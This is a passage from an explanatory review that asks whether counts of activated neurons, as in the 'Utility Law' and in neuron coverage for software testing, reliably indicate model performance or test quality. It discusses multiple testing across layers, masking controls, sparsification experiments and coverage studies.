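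### The sparse autoencoder version

Counting sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons doesn't show which score is right. Cao and colleagues had suitable autoencoders for only two model families, and compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The Llama autoencoders keep the 50 strongest features at each token. The number varies by token in the Gemma autoencoders, so they chose versions that average close to 50.

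Gemma-2-9B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B on all seven benchmarks and activated a smaller share of features on five. On MMLU, Gemma scored 67.2 and activated 9.6% of features, while Llama scored 59.6 and activated 13.0%. Gemma's share was higher on MATH and equal to Llama's on ARC-Challenge. This fits the Utility Law fairly well, but it is only one pair of models, and the seven benchmarks aren't independent tests of the law. Other differences between the two models or their autoencoders could produce the same result.

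The autoencoders may not represent the two models equally well. Their reconstruction loss, which measures the difference between the original activations and the autoencoder's version of them, is between 3.5 and 4.7 for Gemma but about 0.03 for Llama. Larger activations in Gemma could explain some or all of this more than hundredfold gap. If the loss is a squared error, activations eleven times as large would give a loss about 120 times as large with the same relative accuracy. Dividing each loss by the variance of the original activations would make them comparable. If Gemma's autoencoders still missed more of the activity, Gemma's lower share might just mean that they failed to detect some of the concepts it used.

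Changing the threshold had little effect here. Gemma still had the lower share on most benchmarks with the top 10 features per layer instead of the top 50, or with a cutoff at 0.9 of the maximum. The reported correlation between thresholds is 0.984, though with only two models this again mostly reflects differences between benchmarks. Each feature's score is its activation, so these results don't test whether a contribution or gradient score would give the same order. Cao and colleagues say that the shortage of autoencoders rules out a fair comparison between models.

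### Searching for a layer that correlates

Suppose a researcher counts activated neurons separately in each of a model's 32 layers and tests each count for a correlation with correct answers. If there is no real link, each test still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the layers are independent, the chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

A researcher who reported only the most significant layer would therefore have something to report about four times out of five.

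The layers of a real model depend on each other, because each one works on a stream that contains the outputs of all the earlier ones. If all 32 layers gave identical counts, the chance of at least one false positive would be 5%. If they behaved like eight independent groups, it would be 34%. The expected number of false positives is 1.6 in all of these cases, but with dependent layers they tend to occur together. Usually there are none, but occasionally a single accident makes a whole run of neighbouring layers significant, which can look like repeated confirmation.

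Scores and thresholds add more options. Three scores, three types of rule, five cutoffs and 32 layers give 1,440 possible results, of which an average of 72 would be significant at the 5% level even if there were no link. Some methods also need two cutoffs. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), which looks for neurons that help a model spell words, takes the top 1% of neurons by gradient attribution for each word, then keeps those in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 words.

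*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. It summarises each layer's activations on 300 film reviews as a set of components, then correlates every component with whether the review is positive. Some combinations of layer and component have p-values below 0.05. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant activity, which was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

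Liu and colleagues correlated thousands of individual entries of the hidden state with whether an answer was correct, and called the strongly correlated entries "uncertainty neurons", though they belong to the stream between layers and aren't feed-forward neurons. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so about 205 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. But with 2,000 answers, the strongest chance correlation would only be around 0.08, so multiple testing can't explain much larger ones. If the data points were six models instead of 2,000 answers, the same search could easily produce a correlation of 0.9 by chance.

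### Ways to guard against this

The simplest protection is to choose the layer, score and threshold before looking at the correlation. Cao and colleagues came close to this by justifying their threshold by how performance fell when they switched off the selected neurons. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that design choices can seem arbitrary in models with smooth activation functions, and instead looks for the highest sparsity that doesn't noticeably harm the model. Larger models tend to tolerate more sparsity, so a fixed fraction can be a stricter threshold for one model than for another.

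A researcher with no good reason to choose one layer can report them all. *Go Figure* (2025) similarly recommends that brain imaging studies fade weak results instead of hiding them. It points out that the famous salmon image shows only the activity before correction, which led many readers to misunderstand the study. For neuron counts, a plot of the correlation with performance at every layer would show whether the reported layer is typical or an isolated peak.

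The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 32 layers and a level of 0.05, each p-value has to be below about 0.0016. The correction is valid however the layers depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they are similar. It is also very demanding when there are few models. With six models, correcting for 32 layers raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.81 to about 0.97. Cao and colleagues did not search through 32 layers to find the correlation of −0.94 on GSM8K among six models, but if they had, it would not have been significant after the correction.

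A permutation test accounts for the dependence between layers. The researcher shuffles the correct and incorrect labels among the questions, recalculates the correlation at every layer, and records the strongest one. Each shuffle uses the same labels for all layers, which preserves the similarity between them. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher checks whether the strongest real correlation exceeds 95% of the recorded ones.

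Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove every false result. In the dead-salmon experiment, a simple classifier could also predict a review's sentiment from the random network with some accuracy, probably because even random weights preserve information about which words the review contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised one of the same design. For neuron counts, one could run the trained model's answers through the random network and count the neurons they activate. If that count also predicted which answers were correct, it would probably reflect a property of the text, such as its length, rather than the trained model's knowledge.

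The remaining safeguard is to test the chosen method on new data. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier for Gemma-7B on questions from 40 MMLU subjects and tested it on the other 17. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random correct answer a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, was 0.80 when it used hidden states and 0.76 when it used only probabilities and entropy. Claims about different models should be tested on new models, preferably from another family. The layer should then be set as a fraction of the network's depth, because layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but only a third of the way through a 48-layer one.

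## What happens when the counted neurons are switched off

A correlation that holds on new questions and new models still does not show that the activated neurons help produce the right answers. To test whether they do, researchers mask chosen neurons and measure how much the model's performance drops. Masking sets a neuron's value to zero while the model runs, so the neuron adds nothing to its block's output, whatever the text.

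Removing any part of a network may harm it, so a masking test needs a control. The usual control is a random mask, which sets the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero. If the neurons being tested matter for the task, masking them should do more damage than masking random ones.

### Masking tests on benchmarks

Cao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used either the ARC science questions or GSM8K to find the neurons with the highest contribution scores, then masked the top k in each layer, for increasing values of k. Accuracy fell steadily as k rose, and far more steeply than when they masked the same number of random neurons.

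Masking the neurons selected on ARC lowered ARC and GSM8K accuracy almost equally, and both fell rapidly as k rose from 0 to 20. Masking those selected on GSM8K lowered GSM8K accuracy sharply but ARC accuracy much more gradually. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that ARC requires some mathematical reasoning along with other abilities, while GSM8K is mainly mathematical. If arithmetic were simply easier to disrupt, GSM8K accuracy would have fallen faster than ARC accuracy under the ARC mask too.

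But the ARC mask may have been larger than the GSM8K mask. The combined scores that Cao and colleagues report for this model imply that about 4.0% of its neurons activate on GSM8K and 7.3% on ARC. If each mask contained every neuron that passed the threshold on at least one question, the GSM8K mask would have covered about 18,000 neurons and the ARC mask about 33,000. This could partly explain why the ARC mask damaged both abilities. Cutting the masks to the same size would control for this.

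Ying and colleagues chose their threshold of five neurons per layer with a similar test on Llama-3-8B. They looked for a point at which masking greatly reduced performance on everyday questions about the United States but hardly affected ARC. Because they chose the threshold for this gap, their result probably overstates it somewhat. Repeating the test on new questions at the same threshold would give a fairer estimate.

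Masking also can't show which score to use, because neurons selected by either raw activation or the contribution score matter more than random ones. The choice of score changes whether Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B is found to activate the larger share of its neurons.

### Which neurons matter, and how many

These tests show that particular neurons matter, but not that having more or fewer activated neurons changes performance. The random mask and the chosen mask remove the same number of neurons, but one masked model performs much better than the other, so the number of neurons can't explain the difference.

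The count for each answer could even stay about the same while accuracy on arithmetic collapses. If a researcher masked the 14 highest-scoring neurons in a layer and then applied the top-thousandth rule again, the rule would select the next 14.

Ying and colleagues' masking test therefore supports their choice of neurons, but not their hypothesis that activating more of them improves performance. Their main evidence for the hypothesis is still the correlation of 0.95 between neuron counts and scores.

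### Whether a random mask is a fair control

Random masks may also be too weak a control. Masking a set of neurons in one layer removes the sum of their values times their output vectors. If those vectors are roughly perpendicular, the length of the removed part is

√(Σ aᵢ² |vᵢ|²)

where aᵢ is a neuron's value and |vᵢ| the length of its output vector. For example, removing 14 neurons with a value of 3 changes the layer's output 30 times as much as removing 14 with a value of 0.1, if their output vectors are equally long. Most random neurons have small values, so the chosen mask might do more damage simply because it disturbs the network more.

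Switching off many neurons can harm a model even if those neurons held no relevant knowledge. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, found that setting many small activations to zero makes a model's hidden states drift away from those it learned to work with. Performance recovered when they added a small set of learned activations that were the same for every input. Since these additions can't carry information about a particular question, some of the lost accuracy must have come from the drift.

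A few neurons may also be necessary for almost any text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities. If a model had three such neurons, switching off a random 4% of its neurons would include at least one of the three only about 12% of the time, whereas switching off strongly active neurons might include all three.

Comparing tasks partly addresses this problem. In the test by Ying and colleagues, ARC accuracy hardly fell at the chosen threshold, so the mask did not simply break the model. But neurons that are highly active on questions about the United States may be less active on science questions, in which case the same mask would disturb the model less on ARC.

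A better control would match the size of the disturbance as well as the number of neurons. For each selected neuron, the researcher would mask an unselected neuron from the same layer with a similar value of |a| × |v| on the same questions. Matching the activation alone isn't enough, because a neuron's effect also depends on its output weights. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that choosing neurons by activation size alone leads to significant errors in approximating the full model.

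This matching should be possible for neurons chosen by contribution score, since a neuron can have a large value and still do little for the token the model produces. It is harder for neurons chosen by raw activation, because they have the highest values in their layer. In that case, the researcher could leave all the neurons on and add a random vector to the layer's output, equal in length to the part that the chosen mask removes. If either control did as much damage as the chosen mask, the original result would mostly reflect the size of the disturbance. Much less damage from the control would considerably strengthen the case that the chosen neurons matter for the task.

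### Doubling neurons in GPT-2-XL

Researchers can also increase a neuron's value. In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) switched neurons off and increased their values in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model far behind current ones. One task tested whether the model associates invented names ending in a vowel, such as Pelcra, with women. Another tested whether it uses the verb to infer the likely cause of an event, such as Gary in "Gary scared Anna because".

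The experiment used half of the test items to find the neurons that most favoured the expected word over a rival, then zeroed or doubled those neurons' activations on the other half. The table gives the average margin between the two words' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A higher margin means a stronger preference for the expected word.

| Neurons changed | Names, zeroed | Names, doubled | Causes, zeroed | Causes, doubled |
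|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.04 | 3.47 |
| Random 5 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random 50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The effect of zeroing the top neurons depended on the task. On a third task, matching invented words to round or spiky shapes, the model showed no reliable preference to begin with, and zeroing those neurons made little difference.

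Doubling neurons' activations doesn't change how many neurons in that layer are above zero. Doubling 50 of them raised the margin on the causes task from 0.60 to 3.47, so a model's preference can change greatly without more neurons being switched on directly. However, a rise is unsurprising because Duan and colleagues chose the neurons for their effect on almost the same quantity. A larger margin also doesn't necessarily mean better performance, since the model may only have become more confident in answers it already favoured. The names task had only 16 test pairs, and the original preference was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

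### Strong activation without usefulness

The most active neurons are not always the most useful. In *Neurons Are All You Need*, Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues (2026) tested which neurons could transfer a skill from one copy of a model to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and kept a running total of each neuron's activity during training. When the total passed a tuned threshold, the system stored an average of that neuron's learned weights. They then put the stored weights into a fresh copy of the original model, without training it further.

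With 30% of neurons transferred, those selected by the register recovered 91.5% of the fine-tuned model's GSM8K performance. Randomly selected neurons and those with the largest activations recovered at most about 28.5%. All the groups were the same size, so the choice of neurons made a large difference.

The percentages seem to be shares of the fine-tuned model's score, which was between 61% and 63%. If so, 28.5% means an accuracy of about 17% or 18%, compared with about 37% for the original model without any transfer. The poorly chosen transfers therefore probably damaged the model.

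This comparison doesn't cleanly separate activation from usefulness, because the register also measures activation, summed over training. The selected neurons may have had other advantages too, because once a neuron passed the threshold, the system protected its weights from later changes. Alzagatiti and colleagues made the comparison in only one model. The paper doesn't make clear how they measured the "largest activation" or prepared the weights of the other groups, and the implementation details are available only on request. The experiment also concerns which weights to copy, not how many neurons are active while the model answers a question.

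### Changing only the number of active neurons

The missing experiment would vary the number of active neurons while keeping the model, the question and the answer length fixed. One could give a model a question with a fixed written solution and leave, say, 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of its neurons on at each token. The score would be the probability the model assigns to the correct final answer. Each level would need several rules for choosing which neurons stay on, to separate the effect of how many are on from the effect of which ones.

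Testing the union count would require another version of the test, in which the model must use the same limited pool of neurons for the whole answer. This restricts the model more than letting it choose a new set of the same size at each token. Xu and colleagues report that the share of neurons active at every token falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

Research on activation sparsification, which switches off neurons to reduce the computation a model needs, comes close to the first version. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* tested Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen models, mostly on tasks where the model chooses between given answers. Answer length can't change with the number of active neurons on those tasks, because the model doesn't write its own answer. At each token, the sparsification rule keeps the largest values until their absolute sizes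 add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The researchers then look for the critical sparsity, the largest share of values they can remove and still keep at least 99% of the original performance.

Performance stayed nearly the same over a wide range of sparsity. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by refining many tokens in parallel, the critical sparsity was 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but only 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Across the Gemma models, critical sparsity tended to be higher on tasks with higher accuracy, though not consistently. So switching off half or more of the active neurons can leave performance almost unchanged, provided that those neurons have small values.

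These experiments are less informative about counts of the most active neurons. The top-thousandth rule covers 0.1% of a layer's neurons, and sparsified models usually keep at least 10%, so the neurons that Cao and colleagues count would mostly stay on at every level tested.

### The same number, different scores

*Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for choosing which neurons to keep active, at the same activation levels. One rule keeps the neurons with the largest outputs. Another multiplies each neuron's output by the slope of the next token's log probability with respect to that output, which estimates how much switching the neuron off would change the prediction. A corrected version of the second rule adds a term for how switching off one neuron changes the ranking of neurons in later layers.

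The next table gives results for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, when only feed-forward neurons were switched off. The scores are BLEU scores, applied here to written answers instead of translations.

| Share of neurons left on | Largest outputs | Output × slope | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.1 | 17.6 | 27.3 |
| 40% | 24.2 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| 60% | 23.2 | 21.9 | 35.8 |
| 80% | 24.3 | 24.3 | 37.5 |
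| 100% | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

Reducing the share of active neurons from 100% to 80% lowers the score by almost ten points under the first two rules but raises it by 3.6 under the corrected one. Song and colleagues suggest that the score rises because their rule removes neurons that work against the model's output. The model scores higher with 20% of neurons on under the corrected rule than with 80% on under the largest-output rule. The number of active neurons therefore doesn't determine the score, or whether switching some off raises or lowers it.

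BLEU is a rough measure, though. In an example from the appendix to *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, switching off 10% of neurons lowers the score for an answer about eating watermelon seeds from 6.73 to 1.70, although both versions are fluent and reasonable. On a question about missing persons, an answer with half of the neurons off contains nonsense but scores 6.01, close to the full model's 6.39. The answers also differ in length, whereas the missing experiment would keep length the same.

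Training matters as well. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) compared models at 75% and 85% feed-forward sparsity, using average accuracy. Every method that switched off neurons in an already trained Llama model lost more than 10 percentage points at both levels. Models that received further training to work with fewer neurons lost much less:

| Model | Loss at 75% sparsity | Loss at 85% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
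| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

A model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy when most of its neurons are suddenly switched off, but much less if it has learned to work without them. This fits the *Sparsing Law* experiments, in which models with very different activation ratios had similar scores. So a sharp fall in accuracy after sparsification doesn't show how many neurons a task needs.

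Holding answer length constant is especially important for models that reason at length. *Universal Properties* also tested the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which tended to write longer answers as more neurons were switched off. On a general-knowledge test, some answers ran into the length limit, and accuracy fell more sharply than in the ordinary version. On a test of truthfulness, moderate sparsity slightly improved the reasoning model's score. Because switching off neurons can lengthen answers, a union count over the whole answer could rise even though fewer neurons were on at each token.

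## Neuron coverage in software testing

Before large language models came into wide use, researchers were already counting activated neurons to judge how thoroughly a set of tests had examined a network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage for this purpose:

neuron coverage = neurons above a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates, where the inputs are usually images rather than questions. Pei and colleagues reasoned that a test set with higher coverage exercises more of what the network has learned and should therefore reveal more of its errors. Other researchers have since tested this idea, mostly on image classifiers.

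### The analogy with code coverage

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage means the tests may miss bugs. But code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because the same few lines of code process every input. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for each of their 15 networks but activated at most about 33% of the neurons in any of them.

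They also showed that coverage is higher when the inputs are more varied. In a network with 268 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these, and two images of different digits shared 46. A pair of different digits therefore activated about 121 distinct neurons, compared with 94 for a pair of the same digit.

Unlike a line of code, which either runs or doesn't, a neuron computes a value for every input, and the tester chooses the threshold above which it counts as activated. A neuron just below that threshold can still affect the output.

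Errors can also come from combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. The network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car when both activate. A photograph of an ordinary face would activate the first neuron and a photograph of a red car would activate the second, so these two tests would achieve full coverage of the pair but miss the error.

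Coverage also depends on how many inputs the tester uses, and the ranking of networks by coverage can change as that number grows. The next table shows this for the three digit-recognition networks in *DeepXplore*.

| Network | Coverage with 10 images | Coverage with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32.7% | 57.7% |
| Second | 33.1% | 76.4% |
| Third | 25.7% | 83.6% |

The third network has the lowest coverage with ten images and the highest with 10,000.

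### The precedent in ordinary software

Even in ordinary software, code coverage is a weaker sign of good tests than it seems. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) planted small faults in five large programs and measured how many each test suite (collection of tests) caught. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness when they ignored suite size, but the correlation was typically low to moderate among suites with the same number of tests.

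Adding tests tends to increase both the amount of code that runs and the number of faults caught. The number of questions can similarly confound neuron counts in language models. Comparing only test suites of the same size may be slightly too strict, since programmers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so some of the benefit of size could come through coverage. But testers need this comparison to learn whether coverage adds any information beyond the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, not as a quality target.

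### Coverage and robustness across image classifiers

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust, meaning small changes to an image are less likely to change their answer. They trained 25 image classifiers from four families on two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They then attacked each classifier with three methods that alter images slightly to cause errors, and retrained it separately on the altered images from each attack, producing 75 more models.

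They measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an image must be before it can alter the network's answer, so a higher score is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a lower value is better. To compare these with coverage, they used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

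Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness score (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Ignoring ties, a τ of −0.29 means that the model with higher coverage had the lower robustness score in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

These correlations are weak evidence that high coverage is a bad sign. To be significant at the 5% level, τ has to exceed about 0.18 in magnitude for the 56 digit models and 0.21 for the 44 photograph models. The models also aren't independent, because each original has three retrained versions. But the results do not support the idea that high coverage goes with robustness.

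Their comparison is also closer to the Model Utilization Index (MUI) than to the original purpose of neuron coverage, because they used the same test images for every model trained on a dataset and so compared models rather than test sets. A model could have low coverage on a good test set, so the result doesn't directly refute the claim in *DeepXplore*.

Dong and colleagues also compared the change in coverage after retraining with the change in robustness. They found no correlation for neuron coverage. For the photographs, they found a negative correlation between the CLEVER score and top-k coverage, which counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. Ying and colleagues later used much the same rule to compare questions about different countries.

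### Retraining with and without coverage

Pei and colleagues reported that retraining three digit classifiers with 100 of their generated images added to the training data raised average accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding 100 random images or 100 ordinary adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images contain small changes designed to cause errors.

However, Pei and colleagues generated these images with two goals, to activate new neurons and to make similar networks disagree about the answer. The second goal alone could explain the improvement. In three runs of another experiment, the search found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the coverage goal, and 776, 680 and 658 with it. They argue that coverage makes the images more diverse, so the images reveal more distinct problems. But they measure diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its original, which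 shows how much the images changed, not how much they differ from each other.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found coverage-guided methods less effective than gradient-based ones, which alter an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their work and confirmed this finding. But the two kinds of method also alter images in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

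Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, came closer to isolating the effect of coverage by retraining YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, with and without a coverage requirement. They altered photographs of crowds, kept those on which the network did much worse at finding people, and retrained it on them. For some models, they kept an altered photograph only if it also activated more neurons than the original.

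Retraining greatly improved performance on adversarial images, but the coverage requirement didn't add to the improvement. With ordinary alterations, such as changes in brightness, performance improved by an average of 60.3% with the requirement and 63.5% without it. With adversarial alterations, the improvements were 63.5% and 67.2%. These differences are too small to show that the requirement did harm, since there were only two models without it for each kind of alteration. With ordinary alterations, those two models improved by 58.3% and 68.6%, a gap of about ten points. The requirement may also have excluded some useful photographs, leaving fewer for retraining.

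In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised coverage directly by adding a reward for more diverse neuron activity to existing adversarial attacks. Higher coverage led to fewer detected errors, less natural images and a stronger bias towards certain answers. Because the researchers changed the coverage themselves, this is more direct evidence against using it as a target than a correlation across models would be. The unnatural images are a particular problem because errors on them may never matter in practice.

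*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier results looked better because methods that raised coverage often also searched for adversarial images. The paper argues that this search, rather than the high coverage, probably found the errors.

### Finer criteria

Some researchers replied that the idea was sound but the measure was too crude. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) account for how important each neuron is, and report that this helps measure how much the inputs in a test set vary in meaning.

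*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead measures coverage using paths through the network. The method divides the network's score for its chosen answer among the neurons in each layer according to their contribution, working backwards from the output. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form a path. The method groups similar paths from the training data, and a test input raises coverage if its path, or the activity along it, differs enough from those groups.

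Path coverage partly solves the problem of the clown's nose, since a path records which neurons matter together. Switching off the neurons along a path changed the network's answer in 98.9% of cases on average. Path coverage also distinguished test sets of the same size with different numbers of natural errors, which earlier criteria had failed to do.

These results are better than those for plain neuron coverage, but Xie and colleagues point out that a very fine criterion needs a huge number of inputs, many of which differ only slightly in how the network processes them. Detecting errors also doesn't show that retraining on inputs with new paths would improve a model more than retraining on other inputs.

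### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models including Llama-2, BERT and T5, which are much less capable than current models. They left out path coverage, which they considered impractical for this kind of testing. They counted outputs of both the attention part and the feed-forward block as neurons. They averaged each neuron's value over all tokens in a text before applying a threshold, so longer texts didn't automatically activate more neurons.

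Their first experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They altered texts slightly, for example by adding misspellings, and then added to the original set either 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong or, as a control that studies of neuron counts rarely include, 5,000 that it still got right. Both additions raised coverage under most criteria, but the misclassified texts raised it by only 0.32% more on average. Most of the increase therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused errors.

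For plain neuron coverage at the strictest threshold, the difference was larger than average in models that write text one token at a time, such as Llama-2. Their coverage rose by 4.1 percentage points with the wrong texts and 1.9 with the right ones. In BERT and similar models, it rose by 2.6 and 2.4 points. Coverage may therefore contain some information about errors in certain models, but this depends on the threshold.

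Coverage was much better at measuring variety. The researchers compared 5,000 different texts with an equally large set made by slightly varying a tenth of those texts. In Llama-2, neuron coverage at the strictest threshold was 37.1% for the varied set and 28.4% for the repetitive one. A third set, larger than the varied one but still repetitive, reached only 31.3%. On classification tasks, coverage put the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion.

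The share of activated neurons also depended on the mix of categories. In BERT, 2,500 texts from one category activated 59.0% of neurons. Adding another 2,500 from the same category raised this to 67.5%, while adding 2,500 from a different category raised it to 83.0%. Cao and colleagues similarly found that mixing subjects increases the activated share more than adding similar questions does.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. Random changes to texts produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Changes guided by plain neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining neuron coverage with two other criteria produced 2,045, an error rate 4.56 percentage points higher than with random changes.

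That last difference is too large to be chance, but coverage may not be the reason for it. When a changed text raised coverage without causing an error, the guided search put it back in the queue for further changes. The random search seems to have changed only the original texts. Texts in the guided search could therefore accumulate more changes, which might by itself cause more errors. Combining three criteria would return more texts to the queue. Returning the same number of randomly chosen texts to the queue would test this explanation.

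### Judging tests and judging models

Neuron coverage and the MUI are nearly the same fraction, but researchers use them for different comparisons. Software testers keep the network fixed and treat a high fraction as a sign of thorough tests, while Cao and colleagues keep the questions fixed and treat a high fraction as a sign of a weaker model. The poor record of neuron coverage therefore doesn't show whether the MUI is right, and a better record wouldn't have either.

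Ying and colleagues' comparison of countries is closer to software testing because it uses one model and several sets of questions. But they expect a set that activates more neurons to produce more correct answers, while testers expect it to reveal more errors. In both cases, a more varied set could activate more neurons, whatever its effect on the number of errors.

The results on robustness are the hardest to apply to language models. An image classifier gives one label for each image, so there is no answer length to control for, and robustness to tiny changes in an image differs from knowledge. Thresholds also differ greatly. At a threshold of 0.5, BERT's coverage was already 99.9% before Ren and colleagues added any altered texts, leaving almost no room for an increase. The top-thousandth rule is much stricter, so the MUI stays far below 100% even on a benchmark as large as MMLU.

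The control with harmless changes is easier to transfer to language models. To test whether a neuron count can detect wrong answers, a researcher could reword each question and keep the cases where the model's answer is still correct. If the count changes as much between two correct answers as between a correct answer and a wrong one, it is of little use for detecting errors.
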